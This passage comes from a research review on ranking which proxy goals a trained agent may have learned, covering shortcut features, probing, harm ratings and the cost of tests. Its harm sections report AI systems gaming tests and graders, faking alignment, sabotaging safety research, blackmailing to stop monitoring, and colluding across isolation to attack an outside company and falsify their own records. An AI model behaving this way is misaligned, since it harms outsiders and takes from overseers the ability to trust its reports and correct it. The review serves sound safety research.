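The network never receives these two numbers directly. In the basic version, its input is a list of 100 numbers,

$$x=\alpha_s w_s z_s+\alpha_c w_c z_c,$$

where $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions of length 1. The factor $\alpha$ is the feature's amplification, which stands for its size in the input or the number of times the input repeats it. The dish that appeared in six grids is an example of high amplification. Hermann and colleagues can also nest a feature by passing it through several layers of a random network before adding it to the input. The information is still there, but the trained network has to undo more steps to recover it.

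Some use of the shortcut may be reasonable because it does carry information about the label. The researchers therefore compare the network with the best possible classifier for the same data. They present each with 900 combinations of $z_s$ and $z_c$, spaced evenly over a grid, and compute

$$\text{reliance}=\frac{2}{n}\left(\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{s_i})\right|-\left|\sum_i \hat y_i\,\mathrm{sign}(z_{c_i})\right|\right),$$

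where $n$ is the number of combinations and $\hat y_i$ is the decision, coded as 1 or 0. A classifier that follows only the shortcut scores 1, one that follows only the core feature scores −1, and one that weighs them equally scores 0. The shortcut bias is the network's reliance minus the reliance of the best classifier.

When both features had a predictivity of 0.9, networks preferred the more amplified one. With enough amplification, they could prefer a less predictive feature. In one case, the shortcut had a predictivity of 0.85 and the core feature 0.9, but the shortcut was 64 times as amplified. Given how the two features vary together in these data, the best classifier would give the core feature about two and a half times the weight of the shortcut. The trained networks relied on the shortcut more than the best classifier would, and this bias was greater in networks with more layers.

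The bias also depends on nonlinearity. Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. When the features were equally predictive and the amplification ratio was 32, networks with ReLU or tanh, another common nonlinear function, had a larger shortcut bias than networks with no nonlinear function. In a separate experiment with equal amplification, networks preferred a lightly nested feature to a deeply nested one.

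In images, a feature's size plays a similar role to amplification. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, to predict the label of images containing a circle and a square. The circle's colour represented the shortcut feature, and the square's colour represented the core feature. When the two colours were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle grew with the circle's relative size. When the circle covered four times the area of the square, the bias remained even if the circle's colour was less predictive.

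They also tested the idea on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Enlarging the bird, deleting patches of the background or turning the background grey all made ResNet-18 rely more on the bird. To rank proxies for testing, investigators could compare how many pixels or input channels each feature occupies, and treat a proxy as more likely if it occupies much more of the input than the goal does. But all these networks learned from labelled examples, and a reward that arrives many steps after the relevant observation may change which features a network favours.

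Hermann and colleagues also cite a 2020 study in which Hermann and Lampinen gave networks two equally predictive image features. The networks typically favoured the feature that a simple classifier could more easily decode from the untrained network. This suggests that if an agent does not start from a pretrained network, it is useful to probe its network while the weights are still random.

### The kernel explanation

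A theory of very wide networks offers an explanation for this bias. Training such a network is approximately the same as using a fixed table of similarities between inputs, called the neural tangent kernel. For any two inputs, the kernel measures how much a training step on one would change the network's output for the other. The kernel can be split into independent patterns, called eigenfunctions, each with an eigenvalue. The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first. Under squared-error loss, the remaining error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to $e^{-\eta\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue, $\eta$ the learning rate and $t$ the training time.

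Hermann and colleagues used this theory to calculate how sensitive a two-layer network is to the amplification of each feature. Without a nonlinear function, the network was equally sensitive to both. With ReLU, it favoured the feature with the larger product of amplification and class separation. Class separation is the distance of a feature's average from zero, and it rises with predictivity. Two equally predictive features have the same class separation, so the network always favours the more amplified one. For predictivities of 0.85 and 0.9, the separations are about 1.04 and 1.28, so the network favours the less predictive shortcut once it has more than about 1.24 times the amplification of the other feature. The formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size, and it assumes that examples vary little within each class.

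Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, dropped the assumption of little variation and studied data that form clusters. If most waterbirds in a training set appear in front of water and a few in front of land, the photographs with the usual background form large clusters and the exceptions form small ones. Lim and colleagues proved that in a linear network, which has no nonlinear functions, patterns aligned with the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them sooner, provided the clusters' averages are of similar size. These patterns also keep more influence on the finished network if the examples vary within each cluster. Even a linear network can therefore favour a shortcut, which the earlier theory would not predict because it considered only amplification and assumed little variation.

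They also propose a measure of availability for real data. Let $g$ be a list of +1s and −1s that records whether each training example has the candidate feature, and let $K$ be the kernel calculated for those examples. The availability is

$$A(K,g)=\frac{g^{\top}Kg}{\lVert g\rVert^2\,\lVert K\rVert_F},$$

where the denominator removes the effect of the overall size of $g$ and $K$. The value is high when the feature matches patterns with large eigenvalues. Lim and colleagues calculated it from 500 randomly chosen training images and found higher averages for shortcut labels than for correct labels in four datasets.

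The measure is not yet reliable enough to decide a ranking by itself. For the bird photographs with one common loss function, the shortcut's advantage was 0.015 with a spread of 0.045 across five runs, so the measure hardly distinguished the two labels. For the photographs of birds and faces, the researchers chose the shortcut labels by looking at what the trained network predicted, so the results do not show that the measure would have identified the shortcut in advance. The measure also rises when the shortcut correlates more strongly with the correct label, so a ranking that adds it to training correlation counts some of the same evidence twice.

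One shortcut can also hide another that the network learns later. Lim and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 from random weights on bird photographs in which the birds were 40% smaller than usual. Most of the training images showed landbirds, so the network first learned to call every bird a landbird and only later learned to use the background. The background label had lower availability than the correct label throughout training, yet the network's final predictions matched the background label more closely than the correct one. An investigator who ruled out the background because of its low availability would have missed the shortcut that mattered most in the final network.

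Earlier training can also reverse the order. Lim and colleagues trained networks to distinguish cats from dogs in images where most cats were dark and most dogs were light. A network that started from random weights relied on the colour shortcut. A network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs that includes cats and dogs, relied more on the correct label, which also had the higher availability. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) reports a similar effect in language models, which can come to favour grammatical features over superficial ones, but only after abundant pretraining. Availability thus depends on the network as well as the feature, so investigators have to measure it again if they change the starting weights.

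### Colour, shape and random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze study shows how these ideas apply to agents. To make large experiments practical, they reduced the maze to 5 × 5 squares, removed dead ends and drew the objects in pure colours. One training run then took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours. They trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in more than 10 million episodes.

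Researchers first trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights and the training levels. When these agents had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, most strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment, while several had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line, though others still preferred the gem. An investigator who tested only the red line would have concluded that agents learn colour, but one who tested only the green line would often have concluded that they learn shape.

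The agents receive each picture as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a high value in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find the yellow line through either, and training doesn't favour either one. An agent that relies on the red grid can detect a yellow gem but may miss a green line, while one that relies on the green grid can detect both but may miss a red line. An apparent preference for colour or shape may therefore reflect the grid that the agent happened to use.

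To test this explanation, the researchers trained another 100 agents on plain black backgrounds and had them choose between a red line and a green line. The agents split roughly evenly, and many had no strong preference. Their choices in this test accounted for 56% of the variation in how often they preferred a yellow gem to a red line, so the colour grid explains much of the behaviour but not all. One agent preferred a green line to a red line and a red line to a yellow gem, which suggests that it had learned something about both colour and shape. In another experiment, agents trained to reach a red line on a black background could detect it only through the red grid, so the researchers expected them all to make the same choice between a yellow line and a red gem. The agents split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

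Differences between seeds can also be rare. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable. If that is the true rate, an investigator who retrained ten agents would have about a 98% chance of finding no such agent.

"Colour" and "shape" are therefore too broad to rate. Investigators should list "high values in the green grid" and "high values in the red grid" as separate candidates. They should also decide whether they want to know one agent's goal or the goals a training method tends to produce, because results from other seeds can show which goals are common but can't establish what a particular agent has learned.

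### Where the checks can mislead

A successful probe shows that a feature is decodable, but BERT's mistakes with overlapping words show that a model may not use what it can represent. A failed probe, in turn, doesn't prove that the network lacks the feature. In Lovering and colleagues' first experiment, transmitting the labels for "the first number equals the last" took about 398,000 bits for 200,000 examples, nearly twice as many as sending each label without a probe. The researchers explain that probes trained on the small early blocks can overfit, fitting accidents of those examples and then making confident errors on the next block. A probe may also look in the wrong layer or be too simple to decode the feature. To check for such problems, investigators can run the same probe on a feature that the agent must represent, such as its own position in the maze. If that probe also fails, the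 method is probably at fault.

*Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) notes that researchers have extensively criticised the standard definition of probing and that it can lead to paradoxical results. An MDL ratio is best used as one piece of evidence about a candidate's rank.

Human judgements of simplicity are a poor substitute for these checks. Most people could easily see whether a sequence begins and ends with the same number, but this was the hardest of the four targets for Lovering and colleagues' network. Difficulty also varies with the network and its data, so calling a feature "simple" is a guess until someone has measured it in the network concerned. When Cruz and colleagues gave the same four tasks to a different kind of network, with only ten possible symbols instead of 50,000, the ratio for the same-number target was 0.29, compared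 with 0.001 for Lovering and colleagues' network.

### A rating scale

Investigators can combine the three checks into a rating from 0 to 3. The MDL ratio is the proxy's description length divided by the goal's, so low values favour the proxy.

| Rating | Result of the checks | Use in the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Neither the feature nor a visible stand-in reaches the network's inputs | Set the candidate aside and record why |
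| 1 | The goal is clearly easier to extract (ratio above about 1.3), and the proxy does not occupy more of the input | Move the candidate down |
| 2 | The ratio is between about 0.7 and 1.3, the checks disagree, or the probe failed | Let the other criteria decide |
| 3 | The proxy is clearly easier to extract (ratio below about 0.7), or the ratio is unclear and the proxy occupies much more of the input | Move the candidate up |

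The cut-offs are provisional. They come from Cruz and colleagues' experiments, in which GPT-2 needed counterexamples when the ratio was 0.65 or lower and needed none when it was 1.33 or higher. Investigators working with another network should first test the scale on a pair of features whose outcome they already know.

The rating also affects how much weight to give the share of distinguishing levels. A candidate rated 1 can move down the list even if few training levels counted against it. A candidate rated 3 should stay near the top even if somewhat more than 10% of training levels counted against it, because the hyphen remained GPT-2's preferred cue until half of the training prompts contradicted it.

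## How much harm would follow if the agent pursued the feature

The third triage criterion is harm, meaning what people would lose if the agent pursued the candidate proxy with whatever skill it has. The rating assumes that the agent does pursue the proxy, while training correlation and ease of representation provide the evidence for how likely the agent is to have learned it. An investigator who lowers a candidate's harm rating because it seems unlikely will count its improbability twice when combining the criteria.

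Harm depends on how often the proxy and the intended goal require different behaviour in deployment, how much damage results each time, how competently the agent acts in those cases, and whether people can notice and reverse the damage. Frequency and severity can be treated exactly.

### Frequency and loss

Abdel Sadek and colleagues write $\beta$ for the share of deployment levels that are distinguishing, just as $\alpha$ is the share in training. Take a policy that does what is best for the proxy everywhere, and whose regret in each distinguishing level is greater than the constant $C$. It loses nothing in the other levels, so its average regret in deployment is

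$$G^{R}(\pi;\Lambda^{\text{Deploy}})=\beta\bar L>\beta C,$$

where $\bar L$ is its average loss in the distinguishing levels.

Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, 60% of deployment levels are distinguishing and $C$ is 0.5. The policy then loses more than 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 per level on average, even if distinguishing levels were too rare in training to lower its reward noticeably there. If the best possible agent would earn 0.9 per level, this one earns less than 0.6. Pursuing the same proxy would cause no loss in a product whose users never meet a distinguishing level, so investigators have to rate harm for a particular deployment.

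The bound describes the worst way of pursuing the proxy. If the cheese lies on one of two equally short routes to the corner, both routes are equally good for the proxy, but the agent misses the cheese on only one of them. If investigators can measure the average loss of agents that pursue the proxy, that average is a better estimate than $\beta C$.

Regret can also understate harm. It counts only what the designers wrote into the intended reward, so a delivery robot that knocks over passers-by can have zero regret if the reward depends only on parcels. Scaling every level's reward to between 0 and 1 caps the loss, so failing to water a garden and poisoning it may both count as 1. Averaging over levels treats each one as a fresh start, although real damage can carry over from one day to the next.

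### Competent pursuit compared with doing nothing

Regret compares an agent with the best possible one. For judging harm, it is often more useful to compare the agent with one that does nothing, as the coloured-sphere experiment by Shah and colleagues shows. Their agent followed a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, and received a large negative reward. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1. The trained agent kept following its partner even though its observations included its past rewards, which gave it the information it needed to notice the mistake.

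A clumsier agent would have lost sight of the partner at the first obstacle and done less damage. Investigators should therefore check whether the agent is likely to remain capable in situations where the proxy and the goal diverge. If it isn't, it may do little harm even where pursuing the proxy would require terrible behaviour.

Agents may also pursue a proxy only partly. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, an agent earned reward by collecting apples and could pick up shields against monsters. The researchers trained it on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, and tested it on 200-step episodes, in which it often destroyed all the monsters before the end. It went on collecting shields it no longer needed, but it also collected some apples. An estimate that assumed it would pursue only shields would have overstated the loss.

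### Damage that people can notice and undo

Some proxies cause only minor inconvenience. Shah and colleagues gave a language model ten worked examples of arithmetic with two unknown quantities, in which the model asked the user for each value before answering. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" Its apparent goal was to ask at least one question before answering. This wastes a few seconds, but the user notices immediately and there is no damage to repair.

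In a tree-chopping game, pursuing the proxy of chopping as fast as possible could do permanent damage. The agent received reward for each tree it chopped, and trees grew back faster when more of them were standing. Early in training, the agent was so bad at chopping that getting faster always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it usually cut down every tree, and it received almost no reward for a long time before it learned to leave some standing. In versions where no tree could grow back after the last one fell, the forest never recovered. The proxy was the same in both versions, and only the regrowth rule made the damage irreversible, so investigators need to examine the environment as well as the proxy when they rate how reversible the harm is.

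The loss grows in proportion to the time it takes to notice the problem. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 jobs a day and loses 0.2 units of value on each of 5% of them, or 10 units a day. If the operator takes three months to notice instead of one day, the loss is about 900 units instead of 10. Some proxies also give the agent a reason to mislead the people who would notice. In Shah and colleagues' hypothetical case, an assistant that keeps booking restaurants during a pandemic falsely tells its user that vaccinated people cannot catch the disease.

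### What the proxy leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains how a proxy made up entirely of good things can still cause large losses. In the paper's model, people care about several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better. Resources are limited, so more of one eventually means less of another. The agent's objective includes some of the attributes but omits at least one, and the agent keeps increasing that objective until it can go no further.

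If the process settles, every attribute that the agent's objective omits ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could improve its score by lowering that attribute slightly and using the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so the process would not yet have settled.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. Suppose the system starts with 1 for revenue, 1 for engagement quality and 7 for each of the others, a total of 16, and tries to maximise revenue plus engagement quality. As it raises these two together, total value climbs to 20, when all four attributes stand at 5, and someone who checked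 at that point would have concluded that the proxy was working well. Total value then falls to 14.1, with about 7.1 for each of the two attributes the system counts and zero for diversity and well-being.

The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero. A second theorem gives the conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, a large enough change to the world in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable, which holds, for instance, when each further increase in an attribute adds less value and takes more resources. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to outweigh all the gains. Without the condition on large changes, an agent can pursue some incomplete objective to the limit while total value keeps returning to a tolerable level.

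Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways to avoid the loss. If the agent leaves the omitted attributes exactly as they were, a suitably chosen objective produces only gains. People can also revise the objective at regular intervals, which works if the agent wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for them to react.

For a candidate proxy, this suggests asking which valued things it ignores, whether they compete with it for the same resources, and how far they could fall. However, the theorems concern an optimiser that keeps pursuing an objective someone has given it. An agent that has only learned a habit of moving right may never take that habit to an extreme, in which case the argument gives no reason to expect a disaster.

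### Why a strong correlation does not limit the harm

A proxy that matches the goal closely in training can still be very damaging. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts from a base policy, a familiar way of behaving such as ordinary human driving. It calls a reward function a correlated proxy if its correlation $r$ with the true reward is positive in the situations that arise under the base policy. Reward hacking, as the paper defines it, occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

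In their traffic simulation, a few autonomous cars share the road with human drivers, and the true aim is to keep total commuting time low. Average speed is a reasonable proxy because in ordinary traffic higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while everyone on the ramps waited. The true reward fell from about −2,280 under the base policy to −57,380. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a proxy that put too much weight on the price of insulin lowered the true reward from about −72,600 to −599,000.

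The diabetes case also shows how such harm can escape notice. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a policy whose individual decisions closely resembled the base policy's, except that it was likely to give slightly less insulin. Someone reviewing single doses might have seen nothing wrong, but over time these small differences took patients' glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

Their main theorem relates the possible damage to the correlation:

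$$\Delta_{\text{true}}\ge\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}.$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ are the new policy's gains over the base policy in average true reward and average proxy reward, each measured in standard deviations of that reward under the base policy. $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's situations and actions depart from the base policy's. The theorem requires that the base policy sometimes reach every situation the new policy reaches. A high correlation protects true reward only while the new policy behaves much like the base policy. For example, suppose the correlation is 0.9 and the new policy improves the proxy by 2 standard deviations. If $\chi^2$ is 5, true reward must rise by at least 1.1 standard deviations, but if $\chi^2$ is 100, it could fall by up to 2.6.

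These experiments used the proxy as the reward, so the agents were certain to pursue it, as the harm rating assumes. Investigators with a simulator can do the same by training a second agent on the candidate proxy and scoring that agent on the intended goal and anything else they care about. This requires another training run, and the second agent may be more or less skilled than the one under investigation.

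### The grader's score

One of the most dangerous candidates is the score that a program or person gives the agent's work in training. When the grading is sound, achieving the intended goal also earns a high score. An agent that pursues only a high score will do honest work as long as that is the easiest way to get one. When it isn't, the agent may tamper with the tests, mislead a reviewer or interfere with things unrelated to the task.

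The best-known evidence that this can lead to wider harm is a 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Golechha, Black and Bloom describe the study and try to reproduce it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. Anthropic trained language models on coding tasks from its own production training, where the models could pass the tests without solving the problems. Models that learned to do this then misbehaved in unrelated evaluations, where they pretended to share their developers' aims, sabotaged safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

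In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) found a similar effect in Llama-3.3-70B, an openly available model. They trained it on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests, so that cheating was the way to pass. Afterwards the model was more willing to blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, and to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. This wider misbehaviour largely disappeared when the training prompt described the cheating as acceptable, even though the model still cheated. MacDiarmid and colleagues had reported the same.

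Two models can thus cheat in the same way and differ greatly in how much other harm they do. Framing a colleague doesn't help a model pass coding tests, so an investigator who considered only behavior that raises the score would have missed that harm. Jose and Stastny attribute it to an association the model already had between cheating and bad character. They tried to remove the association before the model learned to cheat by training it on documents that presented reward hacking as useful. The model then described reward hacking favorably when questioned, but after learning to cheat it behaved worse than models that hadn't been trained on the documents. A model's statements about a proxy are evidently a poor guide to the harm that would follow from pursuing it.

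Other experiments have found much less misbehaviour beyond the cheating itself. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment*, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute got several open models to cheat consistently but saw wider misbehaviour only in some tests. The model with the highest overall rate, 14.8%, misbehaved 71% of the time in the test about framing a colleague, but only 3% to 10.5% of the time in three of the other tests. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini scored 0% on its main measure of misalignment after learning to reward hack, although they did worse on most of three other evaluations.

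None of this shows that the models had learned a stable goal of getting a high score. Yudelson and Ivanov come closest to testing that in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. They trained two models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b, on varied coding environments that required more than a few different tricks, without telling the models that the tricks existed. The models then cheated more often on new tasks too, but unevenly. In one maze task, they seldom looked for the file that computed the reward, though they could have found and exploited it. A general drive for reward should have raised cheating fairly evenly wherever there was a reward to exploit. Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a collection of tricks and a slight inclination to use them. They found almost no wider misbehaviour, but caution that their training may have been too weak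 and that nearly all of it involved software.

### Agents that studied their scorer

The most serious real incident so far was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, were exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be motivated mainly by wanting to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept cheating, and less by wanting to steal the answers.

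Every part of the harm criterion was unfavourable here. The victim was an outside company whose losses did not affect the agents' score. The agents were highly competent, and together they did things that none could have done alone. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained small deliberate falsifications. They joined the attack even though they recognised it was outside their assigned tasks.

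The incident is less clear as evidence about the agents' goal. The setting was unusual because many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. Some deliberately risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, which is hard to explain if each wanted only its own high score. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary under the same title, confirms that the most common reason for joining in the agents' written reasoning was to learn about the scorer, but others joined to find solutions to particular tasks or to obtain shared resources. Agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have behaved worse in other circumstances. The incident therefore supports a high harm rating for score-seeking in agents with similar abilities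 and access, but it cannot show that score-seeking was a lasting goal of these agents.

The agents believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, and they put much of their effort into defeating that check, which did not exist. What an agent will do for a score depends on what it believes about the grader, so knowing how the grader actually works is not enough to predict the harm.

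### Very harmful but improbable candidates

Shah and colleagues imagine a programming assistant whose goal is to have people click the button that accepts its code. For a long time it writes useful code, because useful code gets clicks. Eventually it breaks into other computer systems, steals billions of dollars and bribes people to accept everything it submits. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible, but know of no concrete technical reason to rule it out.

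A candidate feature is worth testing early if an agent pursuing it could cause a disaster, because a disaster, unlike a smaller problem, may leave nobody able to correct it. A small probability of a very large loss can also outweigh a likely small one.

However, nobody has measured how harmful an imagined disaster would be. Suppose one candidate has a 20% probability and a harm score of 5, and another has a probability of 1 in 100,000 and a harm score of 10 million. Multiplying probability by harm gives 1 for the first and 100 for the second, so the second would rank higher even if its probability were fifty times too high. Anyone could move a third candidate above it by imagining something worse, so the order of testing would depend on who made up the largest harm score.

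This objection is a good reason to distrust the numbers, but not to drop the candidate. In the 2026 attack, agents did break into another company's systems for the sake of a score, which makes part of the story less hypothetical, though they did not steal billions or bribe anyone. The candidate also has a milder form, in which the assistant seeks approval for code it has reason to think is bad. Investigators can test for that without staging a catastrophe, and a positive result would make the severe form more plausible.

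A short scale with a description for each rating limits the influence of invented numbers.

| Rating | What would follow if the agent pursued the proxy | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Deployment would almost never separate the proxy from the goal | Heading right in a game where the coin always stays at the right |
| 1 | Some intended reward would be lost, but people would notice quickly and could stop it | Asking "What's 6?" |
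| 2 | The agent would do worse than an idle one or the existing system, or the loss would go unnoticed for a long time | Following the harmful partner |
| 3 | The damage would outlast the agent's activity, fall on outsiders, or prevent people from stopping the agent | Felling the last tree; attacking another company to study a scorer |

An investigator who gives a candidate a 3 should write down the deployment situation, the steps from the proxy to the damage, and the abilities and access the agent would need for each step. The accept-button candidate gets a 3 if the agent can break into computer systems, but not if it can only suggest edits in a closed program. The scale is a convention that no study has tested, and one drawback is that it gives a 3 to both a dead forest in a game and a worldwide catastrophe. Investigators who think that difference should affect the testing order have to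 argue for it explicitly and write out the steps.

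## What it costs to separate a candidate from the goal realistically

The fourth triage criterion is how much time and computing the decorrelation test takes and how realistic it is. Each test needs a separating shift, a change in the agent's circumstances that stops the candidate proxy and the intended goal from occurring together. Some shifts take an afternoon, while others take thousands of hours of computing. The less demanding ones often put the agent in situations it would never meet in use.

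### Five ways to break the correlation

Investigators can begin by searching logs for natural counterexamples, which are episodes where the proxy and the goal happened to be separated. This requires only the search and some grading, and the situations are real. But if such a separation occurs once in 10,000 episodes, finding 100 cases means searching about a million episodes. The cases may also be unusual in other ways. Suppose a fault in a maze generator occasionally misplaced the cheese, mostly in very small mazes. The agent's behaviour in those mazes might then reflect their size. Logs alone therefore can't establish that the separation caused the behaviour.

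Logs from an older system can help test a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. An investigator could do the same using only the conversations where a candidate and the goal call for different replies.

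The next easiest shift is to change a setting in the program that generates the levels, as Langosco and colleagues did when they moved the coin. Investigators can then generate as many test levels as they want, and because they control the setting, they can more confidently attribute a change in behaviour to it. Some of the new levels still won't separate the two goals, for instance because the agent cannot reach the goal object, and investigators should discard those before counting the agent's choices.

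Editing the agent's observations takes more care, because each edit has to be convincing. Langosco and colleagues compared the network's estimates of future reward for 950 CoinRun images, with and without a visible coin, and found that the coin made no discernible difference at any stage of a level. Edits like these show how part of a network responds to an image, but not where the agent would go. Here, the agent's behaviour at the permeable end wall contradicted its reward estimates. The equivalent for language models is to rewrite a prompt so that only the candidate feature changes.

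Investigators sometimes have to build a new environment because no existing setting separates a candidate from the goal. Ramanauskas and Şimşek built a simplified maze where reaching either object ended the episode, so they could test preferences systematically. But they had to train new agents for it, so their results describe those agents and not the original one.

The most demanding shift is to retrain the agent on data in which the correlation no longer holds. Retraining can show that the correlation contributed to the behaviour. In CoinRun, agents did better when the coin was placed randomly in 2% of training levels, which is good evidence that its fixed position had mattered. But retraining produces a different agent, and placing the coin randomly separates the goal from moving right, the end wall and the coin's usual place at once. The result therefore doesn't show which of these the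 first agent had been pursuing.

### What to budget for

The total cost of a test is roughly

$$E+S\,\bigl(T+kn(r+g)\bigr),$$

where $E$ is the engineering cost, $S$ the number of separately trained agents, $T$ the cost of training each one, $k$ the number of test conditions, and $n$ the number of episodes per condition. Each episode costs $r$ to run and $g$ to grade. For a test on one existing agent, $S$ is 1 and $T$ is zero.

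Building a realistic test takes much more engineering work when the agent uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of calls that read or change files, and letting an untested model act on live systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. To make the simulation convincing, they gave that model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They asked a model to pick the real ending from a real and a simulated one. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6% of the time without these additions and 49.5% of the time with all of them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart.

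Grading costs almost nothing in a maze, where a program can record which object the mouse touched first. For language models, grading can cost more than running the episodes. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) spent about $10,000 generating test transcripts for one of their two techniques and about $33,000 having models judge the transcripts' realism, partly because many transcripts were judged repeatedly. Graders also need checking, and the researchers labelled 65 transcripts by hand to choose a reliable grader for one of their measures.

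Repeated training takes up most of the budget when the question is about a training method. A single run in the grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues took only 40 to 110 minutes on one graphics processor, but their main experiments used 1,200 processor hours and the follow-up experiments about 2,660 more.

### How many episodes a comparison needs

Suppose an agent chooses between a gem and a line, and investigators want to know whether recolouring the line changes its choice. They would like to detect a change from choosing the gem 50% of the time to choosing it 70% of the time. The usual formula for comparing two rates gives the number of episodes in each condition:

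$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

With $p_1=0.5$ and $p_2=0.7$, this is 7.85 × 0.46 / 0.04, or about 91 episodes per condition and 182 in all. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so if the colour made no difference, the experiment would still wrongly report a difference 5% of the time. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so if the true rates are 50% and 70%, the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

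Smaller differences take many more episodes to detect. Telling 50% from 60% takes 385 episodes per condition, while telling 50% from 90% takes about 17, although the formula is less accurate for such small samples. Testing many candidates also increases the number of episodes needed for each test. With ten independent tests at 5% significance, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% if none of the candidates has an effect. Testing each candidate at 0.5% keeps the overall chance below 5%, but raises the number of episodes needed per condition from 91 to 154.

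Investigators also need to know how often an agent with a full preference would reach its target first in their environment. Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested an agent with a visible yellow line and an invisible object, and it stepped on the invisible object on the way to the line about 20% of the time. An agent that pursued only the line would therefore reach it first in about 80% of episodes. In these mazes, a choice rate of 70% is two-thirds of the way from no preference (50%) to a full one (80%).

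### Why more episodes do not replace more seeds

The 91 episodes describe one agent. If the question is what a training method tends to produce, the investigators also need agents trained from different random seeds. Let $\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2$ be the variance in choice rates between agents and $\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2$ the variance between episodes of a single agent. With $S$ agents and $n$ episodes each, the average choice rate has the standard error

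$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{S}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{ep}}^2}{Sn}}.$$

Running more episodes per agent reduces the error from variation between episodes but not the error from differences between agents. Suppose agents' choice rates have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the variance between an agent's episodes is 0.2. Testing one agent for 1,000 episodes gives a standard error of about 20 points. Testing ten agents for ten episodes each gives about 8 points, with a tenth as many episodes in total.

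Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested each of their agents on 1,000 levels, enough to measure an agent's choice rate to within about 3 percentage points. But about half of their 100 agents favored a red line and the rest a green one, so a researcher who trained only one agent could have measured its preference precisely and still have got the opposite result with another seed. They consider experiments like theirs infeasible for the largest AI models, and warn that a finding about one trained model may no longer hold after retraining. If investigators can test only one version of a large model, they should limit their conclusions to that version.

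### Three checks on realism

A separating shift is realistic enough if it passes three checks.

The agent must stay competent during the test, because an agent that wanders until it bumps into something may appear to have a weak preference, or none. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained agents to reach a yellow line and then offered them a blue line and a yellow gem, and some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object. Investigators can check for this by measuring how long episodes last. In these mazes, a trained agent took 4 steps on average to reach an object and a random one took 96. Investigators should look at the median as well as the mean, because an agent that does well in most levels but gets stuck in the rest could have a mean of 200 steps and a median of 4.

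A test that separates a proxy from the goal should change only the relation between them. The original choice between a yellow gem and a red line didn't meet this standard. The line was harder to see in the agent's reduced picture, the gem was a slightly different yellow from the line used in training, and dead ends sometimes made it impossible to reach one object without crossing the other. Inspecting the agent's actual input shows the differences in visibility and shade. A run with one object made invisible shows how often the agent runs into it because of the layout alone.

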